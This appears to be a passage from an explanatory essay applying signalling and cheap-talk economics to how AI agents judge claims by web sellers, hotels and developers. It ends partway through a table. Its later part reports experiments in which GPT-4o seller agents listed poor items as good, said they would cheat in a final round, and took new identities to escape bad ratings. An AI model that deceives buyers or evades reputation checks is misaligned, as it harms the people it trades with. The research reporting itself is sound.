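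Prior reputation can distort comparisons too. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) studies an adviser who agrees with the decision-maker about which option is best but is keener than the decision-maker to see one of them chosen rather than neither. In the example of the two suitcases, if B's value can be at most 0.8, an honest recommendation would lead to a sale 66% of the time for A and only 53% for B, so the shop would always recommend A. If the shop instead recommends B only when it is better by about 0.18, either recommendation leads to a sale 59% of the time, against 50% without any recommendation. An agent should therefore take a recommendation of the less promising product more seriously, and expect some recommendations of the more promising one to be wrong.

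### What a shop with known motives can gain

Shops often earn more on one product than another. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, work out how much a sender can gain from talk when the receiver knows what the sender wants. Their main example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker, but the analysis applies equally well to a shop with two products. Suppose the shop earns 1 from selling the basic model and 2 from selling the deluxe one. Exactly one of them suits the user, and each is equally likely to be the right one. The agent gains 1 from buying the right product and loses 3 from buying the wrong one, so it buys a product only if it is at least 75% sure that product is right.

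Without any information, the agent buys nothing. If it believed every recommendation, the shop would always recommend the deluxe model. But in one equilibrium, the shop recommends the deluxe model whenever it suits the user and also a third of the time when it doesn't. A deluxe recommendation is then right exactly 75% of the time, which makes the agent indifferent between buying and leaving, and it buys half the time. The shop earns 1 on average from a deluxe recommendation, the same as from recommending the basic model, which the agent always buys.

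The shop makes its more profitable recommendation less reliable, which allows the agent to believe the other one. The agent benefits only when the shop recommends the basic model, which happens in a third of cases, so it gains 1/3 per visit on average. It would gain 1 if the shop were always honest.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version of this. For any payoff at least as high as the sender would get without talking, some equilibrium gives the sender that payoff if and only if some way of informing the receiver would give the sender at least that much after every message. The least profitable message therefore limits the sender's payoff. In the example, the shop must sometimes recommend the basic model and earn 1, so it can't average more than 1. If it could commit in advance to the same pattern of recommendations, the agent could buy the deluxe model every time the shop recommended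 it, and the shop would average 5/3.

The result can also be shown on a graph of the sender's highest possible payoff against the receiver's belief. Cheap talk lets the sender join two points on the graph only if they are at the same height, and the resulting curve is called the *quasiconcave envelope*. A sender that can commit to a policy can also join points at different heights. When the sender has a single product and a motive to sell it, neither side gains from cheap talk.

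A sender with constant motives can sometimes be informative even about a single number. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whether the client buys or sells. Suppose the client's ideal holding is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the current holding is 0.5, and the fee is 0.05 per unit. The broker can credibly say whether the ideal is above or below 0.5, because the client then moves to 0.70 or 0.30 and the broker earns the same fee either way. A broker who earned fees only on purchases would always say "above".

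These equilibria depend on the sender being exactly indifferent, which Wolitzky considers a weakness. A shop that earns the same on two suitcases gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth about which is better, so having too many of suitcase A in stock can decide its recommendation. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that some information survives if such hidden motives are unlikely enough, or if they take only a few forms and the sender knows about a larger number of relevant things. An agent should still give less weight to "A is better than B" when the shop might be clearing stock.

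### Rival senders

An agent can also compare what different owners write. Suppose a user needs a step-free room, and the agent knows that exactly one of two hotels has one, but only the owners know which. The right hotel is worth 1 to the user and the wrong one is worth -2. The agent decides to book a hotel if only its owner claims to have step-free rooms, and to look elsewhere if both owners do. The owner of the unsuitable hotel then can't win the booking with a false claim, because the other owner makes the claim too. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders", since the agent responds to disagreement in a way that is bad for both owners.

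The agent's threat to leave has to be credible. If the two claims conflict and the agent picks a hotel at random, it gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 on average, so it is better off leaving. If the agent lost only 0.5 from a mistake, picking at random would yield 0.25 on average, and it would book one of the two. The unsuitable hotel would then gain from lying. Even when the threat is credible, that hotel gets nothing whether it lies or not, so its owner will still lie if they would rather the agent book neither hotel than book the rival.

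Owners who are only somewhat biased check each other more reliably. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. If one wants the receiver's estimate to be too high and the other wants it to be too low, consulting both is always better than consulting one. If both want it too high, consulting both is never better than consulting only the less biased one. A hotel's own page and a booking site that takes a commission both benefit from a high estimate, so an agent learns more by adding a source that benefits from a low one, such as a competitor. The model assumes that both experts know everything. A second source with the same bias can still help if it knows something the first doesn't.

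Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that two senders can reveal even more when the receiver needs to estimate more than one thing. Suppose an agent wants to know a laptop's speed and battery life. The chip's maker wants the speed estimate to be 0.3 too high and has no stake in the battery estimate, while the battery's maker wants the battery estimate to be too high and has no stake in the speed estimate. If both makers know both facts, the agent can ask the chip maker about battery life and the battery maker about speed, and neither has a reason to lie.

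The method also works when their interests overlap. Suppose the chip maker wants speed overstated by 0.3 and battery life by 0.1, while the battery maker wants speed overstated by 0.1 and battery life by 0.3. The agent asks the chip maker for speed plus three times battery life, and the battery maker for three times speed plus battery life, then solves the two equations for both numbers. With the battery maker's answer fixed, the chip maker can raise the speed estimate by 0.1 only by lowering the battery estimate by 0.3. If its loss is the squared distance from the estimates it wants, the first change reduces the loss by 0.05 and the second adds 0.15, for a net increase of 0.1. An equal change in the other direction raises its loss by the same amount, so the chip maker does best to tell the truth.

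Battaglini's equilibrium has the advantage of not relying on punishing disagreement. He required equilibria to survive a small chance that a sender is mistaken about the facts, so even honest senders may sometimes disagree. When there is only one thing to estimate and both biases are large, full honesty fails this test. In 2008, Attila Ambrus and Satoru Takahashi found that full honesty can also fail when only some combinations of facts are possible. If no laptop can be both very fast and very long-lasting, for example, a sender can distort one answer to change which values of the other seem possible.

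Rivalry stops helping if the owners collude. In the hotel example, one company that owns both hotels and earns more from the first can claim step-free rooms only on that hotel's page, regardless of which hotel has them. The two pages then never conflict, and the agent learns nothing. The laptop equations also fail, because a company that controls both answers can choose any pair of estimates. If the company earns the same from both hotels, however, it can credibly say which one suits the user, like the shop with two suitcases. An agent therefore needs to know who owns the pages it compares, but one actor can pose as several sources.

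The table lists the main types of claim, assuming that the agent can't check them and that a false statement brings no penalty.

| Claim | Alignment it needs | Can it inform the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| "The best quality", from one page | The owner would lose by overselling | Not if the owner wants every sale |
| Directions for using a site the agent has already chosen | Both sides want the task completed | Yes |
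| "For left-handed users" | A mismatched sale costs more than it earns, or the claim drives away better customers | Yes, if either holds |
| "A is better than B", from a shop that sells both | The shop earns about the same from each | Yes, but a product with a better reputation gets recommended too often |
| "Stronger on price than on support" | The agent knows how much the owner gains from each impression | Yes, because praise for one lowers the estimate of the other |
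| A recommendation of the more profitable product | The agent knows what the shop earns on each product | Only partly, and the less profitable recommendation is more reliable |
| Claims by two rivals about the same facts | Separate owners, with opposed biases or a shared fear of losing the customer | Yes, unless they collude |
| Matching claims on two pages with one owner | The same as for a single page | No more than one page could |

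## Signals that cost more when the claim is false

A shop that wants every sale can't convince an agent that its only suitcase is good just by saying so, but it may be able to do something that a seller of bad suitcases would not find worth copying. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when this is possible, using job applicants as his example. Some applicants produce output worth 1 to an employer and others produce output worth 2. The employer can see only their education. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive applicants *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2, partly because they find it easier.

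Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If the required amount is above 1, meeting it costs the less productive applicants more than the extra 1 in pay, but as long as it is below 2, the more productive applicants still gain by meeting it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the applicants correctly, even though education adds nothing to what they produce.

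Spence assumes that the signal costs able applicants less, and calls this assumption critical. Economists now usually state a version called the *single-crossing condition*, which requires each extra unit of the signal to cost less, relative to what it earns, for a sender whose claim is true. The name comes from a graph on which the indifference curves of the two kinds of sender cross only once.

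### How much of a signal is enough

Suppose being believed is worth 6 to the owner of any page, sound or unsound, and the signal is a set of worked examples with real output. A developer whose tool works can record them at a cost of 1 per unit, while one whose tool fails has to fabricate them at a cost of 3 per unit.

If the agent requires 2 units, the owner of an unsound page would spend 6 to gain 6, and so has no reason to produce them. The owner of a sound page spends 2, keeps 4, and would be willing to produce up to 6 units. Any requirement from 2 to 6 units therefore separates the two, though the unsound page's owner breaks even at 2 and the sound page's owner breaks even at 6. In the earlier pool of 60 sound and 40 unsound pages, the agent would accept all the sound pages and none of the unsound ones, earning an average of 0.6 per page it meets instead of zero.

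An agent learns no more by requiring 5 units than by requiring 2, and sound owners have to produce 3 more. Economists usually focus on the lowest level that works. An agent that sees slightly more than 2 units can infer that no unsound page could have gained by producing them, so it has no reason to demand 5.

Even the lowest level can leave sound owners worse off than with no signal. If 80% of pages were sound, the agent would accept every page without a signal, and each owner would get 6. Once the agent expects the signal, sound owners keep only 4, while the agent's earnings rise from 0.4 to 0.8 per page. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) compares separation with pooling in a more general model and finds that separation is worth its cost if, for example, senders differ enough.

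Now suppose that new tools make fabrication cheaper.

| Unsound page's cost per unit | Lowest level that separates | What a sound page keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | none | – |

As the gap between the two costs narrows, the signal still works, but sound owners have to produce more of it. When both costs are 1, sound and unsound owners both gain from sending the signal at any level below 6, and neither gains above that. At 6 both break even, so a sound owner has no more reason to send the signal than an unsound one.

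The ratio of the two costs matters more than their size. If tools cut both costs to a tenth, 20 units of the signal would separate sound pages from unsound ones, and sound owners would again pay 2. Lower costs stop the signal from working only if there is a limit to how much of it a page can show. If readers can't tell 10 units from any larger amount, the owner of an unsound page can spend 3 to reach that limit and gain 6.

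Two models apply this reasoning to AI. In *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren, 2026), workers can buy AI output that employers can't tell from the workers' own. An equilibrium that reveals every worker's ability always exists, but purchases by weaker workers raise the standard, so the most able may work harder than they did before AI. If the output has no value except as a signal, every worker's payoff approaches that of the least able as the price of AI output falls towards zero, and the benefit of revealing greater ability disappears. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) finds that strong and weak applicants may instead settle on the same application. With AI, a weak applicant can sometimes produce a slightly better application more easily than a strong one working by hand, so a strong applicant would need a large and difficult improvement to stand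 out.

A signal can also remain useful if only some owners of unsound pages can fake it. Suppose a tool lets the owners of half of the 40 unsound pages produce the signal at a cost of 1, while the rest still pay 3. With a requirement of 2 units, all the sound pages and half of the unsound ones meet it, and the agent should accept these pages, as in the earlier table. If the owners of 32 unsound pages had the tool, the sound share would drop to 65%, just below the two thirds the agent needs, and it should decline them all. Owners of sound pages would then lose their sales even if they had never used the tool.

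### Burned money and advertising

Some signals, such as a billboard, cost a bad hotel as much as a good one. Economists call spending on such signals *burned money*. It would fail in the example above because both kinds of owner gain 6 from being believed. It can work if owners with better facts gain more from a higher estimate.

In 2000, David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks added burned money to Crawford and Sobel's game. Suppose the agent expects the hotel owner with a bias of 0.12 to burn 0.24*q*, in the same units as the owner's losses, when the hotel's quality is *q*. If the quality is 0.60, the owner would like the agent to estimate 0.72, but that would require burning an extra 0.029 to avoid a loss of 0.014. The owner therefore burns the expected amount, and the agent learns the exact quality.

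Owners burn 0.12 on average this way, which brings their total loss to 0.134, compared with 0.050 when they use two vague categories and 0.098 when the agent ignores them completely.

Kartik (2005), in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, confirmed that senders can reveal everything by burning money, but found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem. The theorem said that in any cheap-talk equilibrium, the best senders could start burning money to reveal themselves without reducing the number of cheap-talk categories below them. Kartik could prove this only with one fewer category, unless an extra condition holds, as it does in the hotel example. He also showed that as the amount senders can burn shrinks to zero, the possible outcomes return to those of cheap talk. A token fee therefore adds almost nothing to what a page could already convey in words.

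Spending on advertising can signal a product's quality because buyers of good products come back. The economist Phillip Nelson argued in 1974 that an advertisement for something buyers can judge only by using it may be informative simply because the seller paid for it, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalized the idea in 1986. Suppose a seller earns 2 per sale. If the product is sound, each new customer buys it four more times and is worth 10. If it is unsound, the customer never returns and is worth 2. Spending between 2 and 10 on advertising per new customer is then profitable only if the product is sound, regardless of the advertisement's content.

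The seller of an unsound product can sometimes afford to spend more on advertising than the seller of a sound one, for example if the unsound product is so cheap to make that one sale earns 12. The agent should then count heavy advertising against a product. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, sellers can also signal quality through their prices, so a good product may need little or no advertising.

An agent can use this signal only if it remembers bad purchases and has some idea of what the seller spent. If it starts every task with no record of earlier ones, it may buy the unsound product repeatedly, and a new customer is then worth 10 to either seller. Advertising should therefore be more informative about a data tool that an agent calls every day than about a suitcase that a user replaces once a decade.

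### When the lie itself is costly

Some claims take more effort to make when they are exaggerated. For example, a hotel that wants to look better than it is may have to stage photographs or falsify records. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models this as a lying cost, which reduces the sender's payoff by *k* times a measure of how far the claim is from the truth. Kartik mentions that this cost could also come from later penalties or a dislike of lying.

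In his main example, a hotel of quality *q* that claims a score *m* pays *k*(*m* − *q*)², on top of its usual loss from the agent's estimate. Suppose each quality leads to a different score, so the agent can work out *q* from *m*. If an owner raises the score just enough to pass for a slightly better hotel, each unit added to the estimate is worth 2*b* to them. Each unit added to the score costs 2*k*(*m* − *q*). If the score rises by *m*′ for each unit of quality, the gain and the cost balance when

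*m*′ = *b* / (*k*(*m* − *q*)).

Let *i* be the *inflation*, *m* − *q*. For each unit of quality, it changes by *b*/(*ki*) − 1, which is positive while *i* is below *b*/*k* and approaches zero as *i* approaches *b*/*k*. The owner of the worst hotel tells the truth, and inflation rises towards *b*/*k* as quality increases. If the scale has no upper limit, claims can keep rising with quality, so even a very small lying cost allows every sender to separate.

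Most scales on the web have a maximum. With *b* = 0.12 and *k* = 1, a hotel with a true quality of 0.95 would need to claim about 1.07, but the scale ends at 1. Kartik proves that full separation is impossible on such a scale, however high the cost of lying. In the equilibria he studies, lower-quality senders separate and the best all make the highest possible claim. The table shows what each score means in the hotel example, first with *k* = 1 and then after new tools have cut the cost of lying to a quarter.

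| Score on the page | True quality if *k* = 1 | True quality if *k* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| 1.0 | anything from 0.83 to 1 | anything from 0.56 to 1 |

An agent that knows *b* and *k* can decode every moderate score exactly, but it can't tell a hotel at 0.85 from a perfect one if both claim "10 out of 10". Its best estimate of the quality of a hotel making that claim is 0.92 when *k* = 1 and 0.78 when *k* = 0.25. If it doesn't know *k*, even a moderate score is ambiguous.

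An owner who doesn't exaggerate is underrated. If the owner of a hotel at 0.58 wrote 0.58 when *k* = 1, the agent would take it for a hotel at 0.46. Yet owners as a group benefit from the cost of lying. Their average loss is about 0.027, roughly half their loss with two cheap-talk categories, and the agent's squared error drops from 0.035 to 0.0004.

The effect of a very small cost depends on the model. Kartik finds that when the scale has a top, almost everyone makes the highest claim, and only differences in wording can still convey the cheap-talk categories. *Private Languages* (2026) instead models senders whose reporting costs depend on a private anchor. Under its assumptions, reports become almost fully revealing as the cost shrinks towards zero, but convey no information when it is exactly zero.

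Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, attach the cost to misleading the receiver rather than to the literal words. A hotel owner can then write "best hotel in town" without incurring the cost if nobody takes the phrase seriously. In Crawford and Sobel's game, raising this cost has the same effect as lowering the sender's bias. A sender who always wants a sale can also become honest if misleading the buyer costs at least as much as the sale is worth.

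### What cheap writing did to cover letters

The best evidence on what happens when a written signal becomes easy to produce comes from Freelancer.com, a site where freelancers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024. They had a language model score a large share of the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how closely they addressed the job, and used click records to estimate how long each took to write.

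Before ChatGPT came out, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. Even then, freelancers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the job post and writing the proposal. But those who spent more time wrote better-tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

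After language models spread, the same improvement was worth only $14.85, and a proposal's score no longer predicted how the job would turn out. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took more time tended to score lower. Overall, proposal scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a freelancer from the differences.

Galdin and Silbert estimated how the loss of signalling affects hiring by simulating the earlier market with proposals that conveyed no information. Employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Employers were still slightly better off because wages fell by 5%. An agent that buys at fixed prices would not benefit from such a drop.

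Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the site's AI tool, which only freelancers with certain memberships could use. Their data cover 5.8 million applications over eight months in 2023. Access to the tool made letters more tailored and helped the weaker writers most, narrowing the gap that Spence's condition depends on. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%.

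The link weakened by 36% even for letters written without the tool, although some of those freelancers may have used other AI software. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so honest effort lost value too. Employers gave 22% more weight to freelancers' reputation scores when deciding whom to contact, which favours people who already have a record. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole change.

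Other experiments found effects in the same direction, though some were smaller. Columbia Business School describes experiments by Bo Cowgill and colleagues in which generative AI reduced evaluators' ability to tell skilled candidates from less qualified ones by 4% to 9%. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports field experiments in which language models improved weak applicants' letters most, but mainly in standard passages that mattered little, so the applicants got no more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

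### Domains, documentation, code and certificates

Of the signals on a web page, detailed documentation is the most like a cover letter. It used to be harder to write when the claim was false, because a developer needed days to describe the functions and error messages of a tool that didn't work. A language model can now do it in minutes, so length and polish are very weak evidence that the tool works. Specific details may still help if the agent can test them, but then they are hard evidence.

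A domain's age is some evidence against a short-lived fraud, even though anyone can buy an old domain. Spence distinguishes signals, which people can choose to change, from *indices*, which they can't, and he counts age as an index. A domain's age is an index only while the domain stays with the same owner. But buying an old domain can still cost a fraudulent shop more than an honest one. Suppose an old domain costs $300. A shop that keeps it for ten years pays $30 a year, while a fraudulent shop that has to abandon its domain every month pays $3,600 a year. Age doesn't help rule out a mediocre shop that has survived for ten years, and it means nothing if someone has broken into the site. A young domain is weak evidence of fraud, because every honest shop starts with one.

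A developer who has already written a working tool can publish its source code with almost no effort. A developer without one used to have to write it, but can now copy a public project or ask a language model for plausible code. A long history of changes is not much harder to fake, because Git, the standard system for recording changes, lets developers set the dates themselves. Publishing is still riskier for a developer with something to hide, because somebody may read the code and find it. That risk depends on people reading the code and on the service actually running the published version.

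Every applicant for paid certification pays the same fee, so certification costs more for unsound pages only if they fail the audit more often and have to reapply. Suppose a certificate is worth 6 to any page owner, and sound pages pass the audit 95% of the time and unsound ones 30% of the time. Before the fee, each application is worth 5.7 on average to the owner of a sound page and 1.8 to the owner of an unsound one. Any fee between those amounts deters owners of unsound pages while leaving it worthwhile for owners of sound pages to apply. If the certifier passes everyone, no fee can deter only the owners of unsound pages.

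Website owners with something to hide may be the most eager to buy a certificate from a lax certifier. The economist Benjamin Edelman reported in 2011 that websites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of online trust seals, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified sites. An agent that sees a seal therefore needs to know how many applicants the certifier rejects.

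## Penalties that arrive after the claim is believed

A developer who records worked examples does that work before any agent reads the page, even if everything on the page is true. A penalty for lying comes later, once the agent has acted and found out the truth, and an honest owner rarely incurs it. If a false claim earns its owner an extra *g* and leads to a loss of *F* with probability *r*, the owner can expect to gain from lying only when *g* is greater than *rF*. The agent can't check the claim before acting, but it can consider whether the owner would have risked making it if it were false.

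### Losing future customers

Suppose a shop sells suitcases for 8 each. A good one costs 4 to make and a poor one costs 2, so the shop earns 4 by sending the good suitcase it promised and 6 by sending a poor one. Agents stop buying from the shop once they notice that it has cheated them. Let *δ* be how much the shop values its next sale relative to this one, allowing for the wait and for the chance that there won't be a next sale. Honesty then earns 4 + 4*δ* + 4*δ*² and so on, which adds up to 4/(1 − *δ*), while lying earns 6 once. The shop stays honest if

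6 − 4 ≤ 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

The left side is the one-time gain from lying, and the right side is the discounted value of the trade the shop would lose. The condition holds if *δ* is at least 1/3, but small changes to the example make it much harder to meet.

| Situation | Lowest *δ* that keeps the shop honest |
|---|---|
| Agents notice every lie at once | 0.33 |
| Agents notice one lie in four | 0.67 |
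| Agents notice only after ten sales | 0.90 |
| Agents notice at once, but competition cuts the price to 4.5 | 0.80 |

Klein and Leffler (1981) analyzed the case in the last row in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They showed that repeat business keeps sellers honest only if the price is far enough above cost for the lost profits to outweigh the gain from cheating. An agent that always buys from the cheapest seller can therefore make the claims it relies on less reliable, because it leaves honest sellers with little to lose. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* attributes to Klein and Leffler the argument that buyers who don't know a seller's costs can judge its margin by what it has spent on advertising.

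A good record is also better evidence for claims where the shop would gain little by lying. If *δ* is 0.9, the shop's future trade is worth 36 to it, so it has no reason to lie for a gain of 2 but would lie for a gain of 50. An agent that has bought ten cheap suitcases from the shop without trouble has learned little about whether to send it a large deposit.

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) studied a receiver who must decide whether to trust a sender with uncertain motives. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may at some point benefit from exploiting that credibility. A dishonest sender can therefore have as accurate a record as an honest one until the stakes are high enough. The danger also grows near the end of a relationship. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* cites a 2010 study by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu in which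 negative feedback about eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

### Mistakes and excessive caution

So far, a false claim has always revealed a dishonest sender, but honest sources make mistakes too. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to senders with imperfect information, such as financial gurus, and found that a dishonest one can mislead the public repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

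Suppose a travel site predicts whether guests will like a hotel, and its own information is right 90% of the time. An honest site reports what its information indicates and is wrong 10% of the time. A dishonest one reports the opposite in one case out of five, so it is wrong 26% of the time. If an agent initially considers both kinds of site equally likely, one wrong prediction lowers the probability that the site is honest to 28%. Five correct predictions in a row bring it back to about 50%. The dishonest site can therefore lie occasionally and regain the agent's trust, though an agent that keeps a long enough record will usually detect the dishonesty.

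Honest senders may also stay silent to protect their reputations. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an adviser either shares the listener's goals or always wants the listener to do more of something, such as buying a risky asset. A hotel directory of the biased kind would praise every hotel because it earns commissions. If half of all directories are biased and an honest one is right 90% of the time, praise raises the probability that a hotel is good from 50% to only 63%. Criticism lowers it to 10%, because only an honest directory would criticize.

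Praise also makes the directory look more biased, even if the hotel turns out to be good. An honest directory that wants agents to trust it in future may therefore criticize a hotel it believes is good. Morris shows that if an adviser cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information. But the same concern makes biased advisers more careful and helps listeners tell honest advisers from biased ones, so reputation may still do more good than harm.

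### Cheap new names

A shop that has ruined its reputation may be able to reopen under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, examined what happens when anyone on the internet can easily do this. If agents treat a new shop as well as an established one, a cheating shop loses nothing by starting again, and the condition for honesty fails however much the shop values the future.

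Agents can restore the incentive by treating newcomers worse. Suppose agents pay a new shop *D* less for its first suitcase, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.9. A shop that cheats gains 2 now but must accept the lower price again at its next sale, which costs it 0.9*D* in today's terms. Cheating stops paying when *D* is at least about 2.22. Honest newcomers must accept the lower price too, because agents can't tell them from cheats with a new name.

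Friedman and Resnick call this "paying dues". In their model, many players meet at random, eventually leave, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. They prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers pay dues. The poor treatment of newcomers is therefore a consequence of letting people change names. An entry fee would let agents trust newcomers immediately, but it would keep out small sellers who can't earn it back. An alternative is to give each seller one free identity that can't be replaced, but someone would have to make sure that nobody gets two.

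On the open web, where people can easily take new names, an agent should treat a clean record as evidence only if it is long. If a shop opened last week, having no complaints doesn't show whether its owner is an honest new seller or a fraudster who has already run other shops under different names.

### Guarantees and stakes

A seller can also promise to pay if its claim proves false. Suppose 5% of sound suitcases and 60% of unsound ones break within two years, and being believed is worth 6 to either seller. A promise to pay 20 for each broken suitcase costs the seller of sound ones 1 on average and the seller of unsound ones 12, so only the first profits from making it. Any payment between 10 and 120 deters the seller of unsound suitcases and still leaves the seller of sound ones with a gain.

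The economist Sanford Grossman argued in 1981 that when sellers can offer such guarantees, buyers should expect a product without one to be of the lowest quality. Sellers of anything better then have a reason to offer a guarantee, so buyers can also learn from its absence.

The strength of the threat depends on how often agents claim the payment after a purchase. If they claim on only a quarter of broken suitcases, the payment has to exceed 40 to deter the seller of unsound ones. The seller must also still be there to pay, and a shop that plans to disappear can promise any amount because it won't have to pay it. A stake solves this problem if someone other than the seller holds the money from the start.

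*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* tests stakes of this kind, called escrow-backed warrants, in simulated markets where OpenAI's GPT-4o played all ten sellers and all ten buyers for ten rounds. The suitcase example above uses the experiment's prices and costs. The market set one price for items listed as good and another for items listed as poor. Buyers saw the true quality only after buying, and then rated the seller. In half of the markets, sellers could also attach a warrant, with 8 at stake on an item listed as good. A successful challenge cost the buyer a fee of 1 and paid out the 8.

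An honest sale of a good item earns the seller 4. A false one earns 6, minus 8 if the buyer challenges it. If buyers challenge false claims with probability *p*, lying is worth 6 − 8*p* on average, which is less than 4 when

*p* > 1/4.

Cheated buyers have an incentive to challenge, because they lose 4 by doing nothing but end up 3 ahead after a successful challenge. If they always challenge, a seller loses 2 by making a false claim.

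The threshold of a quarter applies to a seller that could have supplied a good item instead. A seller with only poor items earns 1 by describing them honestly, so honesty is more profitable only when *p* is above 5/8. The experiment's spending limit also raises the threshold. Sellers had 18 to spend on production in each round, enough for four good items or nine poor ones. Four honest sales earn 16, while nine false ones earn 54 − 72*p*, so buyers would need to challenge just over half of the false claims to make honesty more profitable.

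The researchers ran each kind of market five times. The table shows the averages per run.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Items sold | 357 | 462 |
| Good items sold as good | 216 | 365 |
| Poor items sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total utility | 776 | 1,485 |

Both sides did much better with warrants, because sellers made more good items. But the penalty alone can't explain the change. Buyers had enough money to buy every item, and they did, so bad ratings cost sellers nothing. Sellers could also list an item falsely without a warrant and still make a profit of 6. Sellers who understood this and cared only about profit would have lied about every item in both markets, but these sellers lied about 13% of items in the market without warrants and 3% in the market with them.

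The GPT-4o sellers may have been more honest than their incentives required, or they may have believed the statements in their instructions that buyers might not buy everything and that better ratings could attract more buyers. Warrants can deter a seller that realizes these statements are false only if buyers reject claims of high quality that have no warrant.

The researchers also posted alarming messages in a channel where sellers could talk to one another.

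| Message to sellers | Poor items sold as good: ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |

After the message about a price war, deception with warrants stayed close to the level with ratings alone. The paper concludes that warrants are most vulnerable when pressure squeezes profit margins. But the message didn't change any prices or margins, and the results varied so much between runs that a difference of 1.8 means little. Deception was also far lower in all these markets than in the original ones, where it was 45.8, so it is hard to say the pressure made sellers less honest.

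To find out whether sellers would abuse the rating system, the researchers asked them questions in every round of the markets without warrants. Asked to imagine that the current round was the last, sellers always said they would switch to poor items. Asked about a seller with many bad reviews for fraud, they favoured starting again under a new identity in 63.4% of answers. In 43.4% of answers, the seller planned to sell poor items at the start, while buyers knew nothing about that seller.

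These were hypothetical questions with two possible answers, but sellers did take new identities about 10.6 times per run, or roughly once per seller. They also listed an average of 131.6 poor items as good in these runs, nearly three times as many as in the runs compared with warrants. With only five runs of each kind, the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may infer more quickly that a false listing without a warrant carries no risk.

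### Legal liability

The law can penalize fraud even if the seller never offered a guarantee, and the penalty doesn't have to eliminate all the profit from fraud. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* points out that a firm may prefer selling high quality at a high price to committing fraud at the same price and risking punishment. In the suitcase example, an expected fine of 3 would reduce the profit from lying from 6 to 3. Lying would still be profitable, but less so than honesty, which would earn 4.

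When few lies are caught, the fine needed to deter them can be very large. If the authorities catch one false sale in 50, an expected fine of 3 requires an actual fine of 150. A shop with assets of 50 can't pay that, so its expected fine is 1 and it will lie. An agent should therefore give more weight to a factual claim from a company with a known address and substantial assets than to the same claim from an anonymous shop, or from one in a country whose courts the user can't realistically reach.

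Liability also affects which wording is credible. Without liability, the hotel's vague "better than basic" was more credible than an exact score. But a court can do little about such a phrase. American law, for example, generally treats vague boasts such as "the best hotel in town" as puffery that no reasonable customer would rely on. A court can punish a hotel that falsely claims to have a lift or step-free rooms, so where the law is effective, a specific statement deserves more trust than a vague one, even if the agent can't check either before booking.

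### Liability, visible treatment and reputation compared

Two sets of experiments compare such penalties in markets for expert services, such as repairs or medical treatment, where only the expert knows what the client needs. In each market, four experts compete for four clients, and each client is equally likely to have a big or a small problem. A client gains 10, minus the price, if an expert solves the problem, and gets 1.6 by staying away. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the small one costs 2 and solves only small problems. Experts post a price for each treatment.

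With no rules, an expert can provide the small treatment, charge for the big one and leave a big problem unsolved. Under *verifiability*, clients can see which treatment they received, so the expert has to charge the matching price, but clients still don't know which treatment they needed. Under *liability*, the expert must solve the problem, but can still charge for the big treatment when the small one would be enough.

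In theory, verifiability should be enough to keep experts from recommending the wrong treatment, because competition should push them towards prices that earn the same profit on each one. For example, an expert who charges 3 for the small treatment and 7 for the big one makes a profit of 1 either way, and so has no reason to recommend the wrong one.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran the experiment with people and with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, telling some experts to maximize their own payoff and giving others no goal. The table shows how many clients went to an expert when the two met only once.

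| Rule | People | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.1, experts with no stated goal | GPT-5.1, self-interested experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
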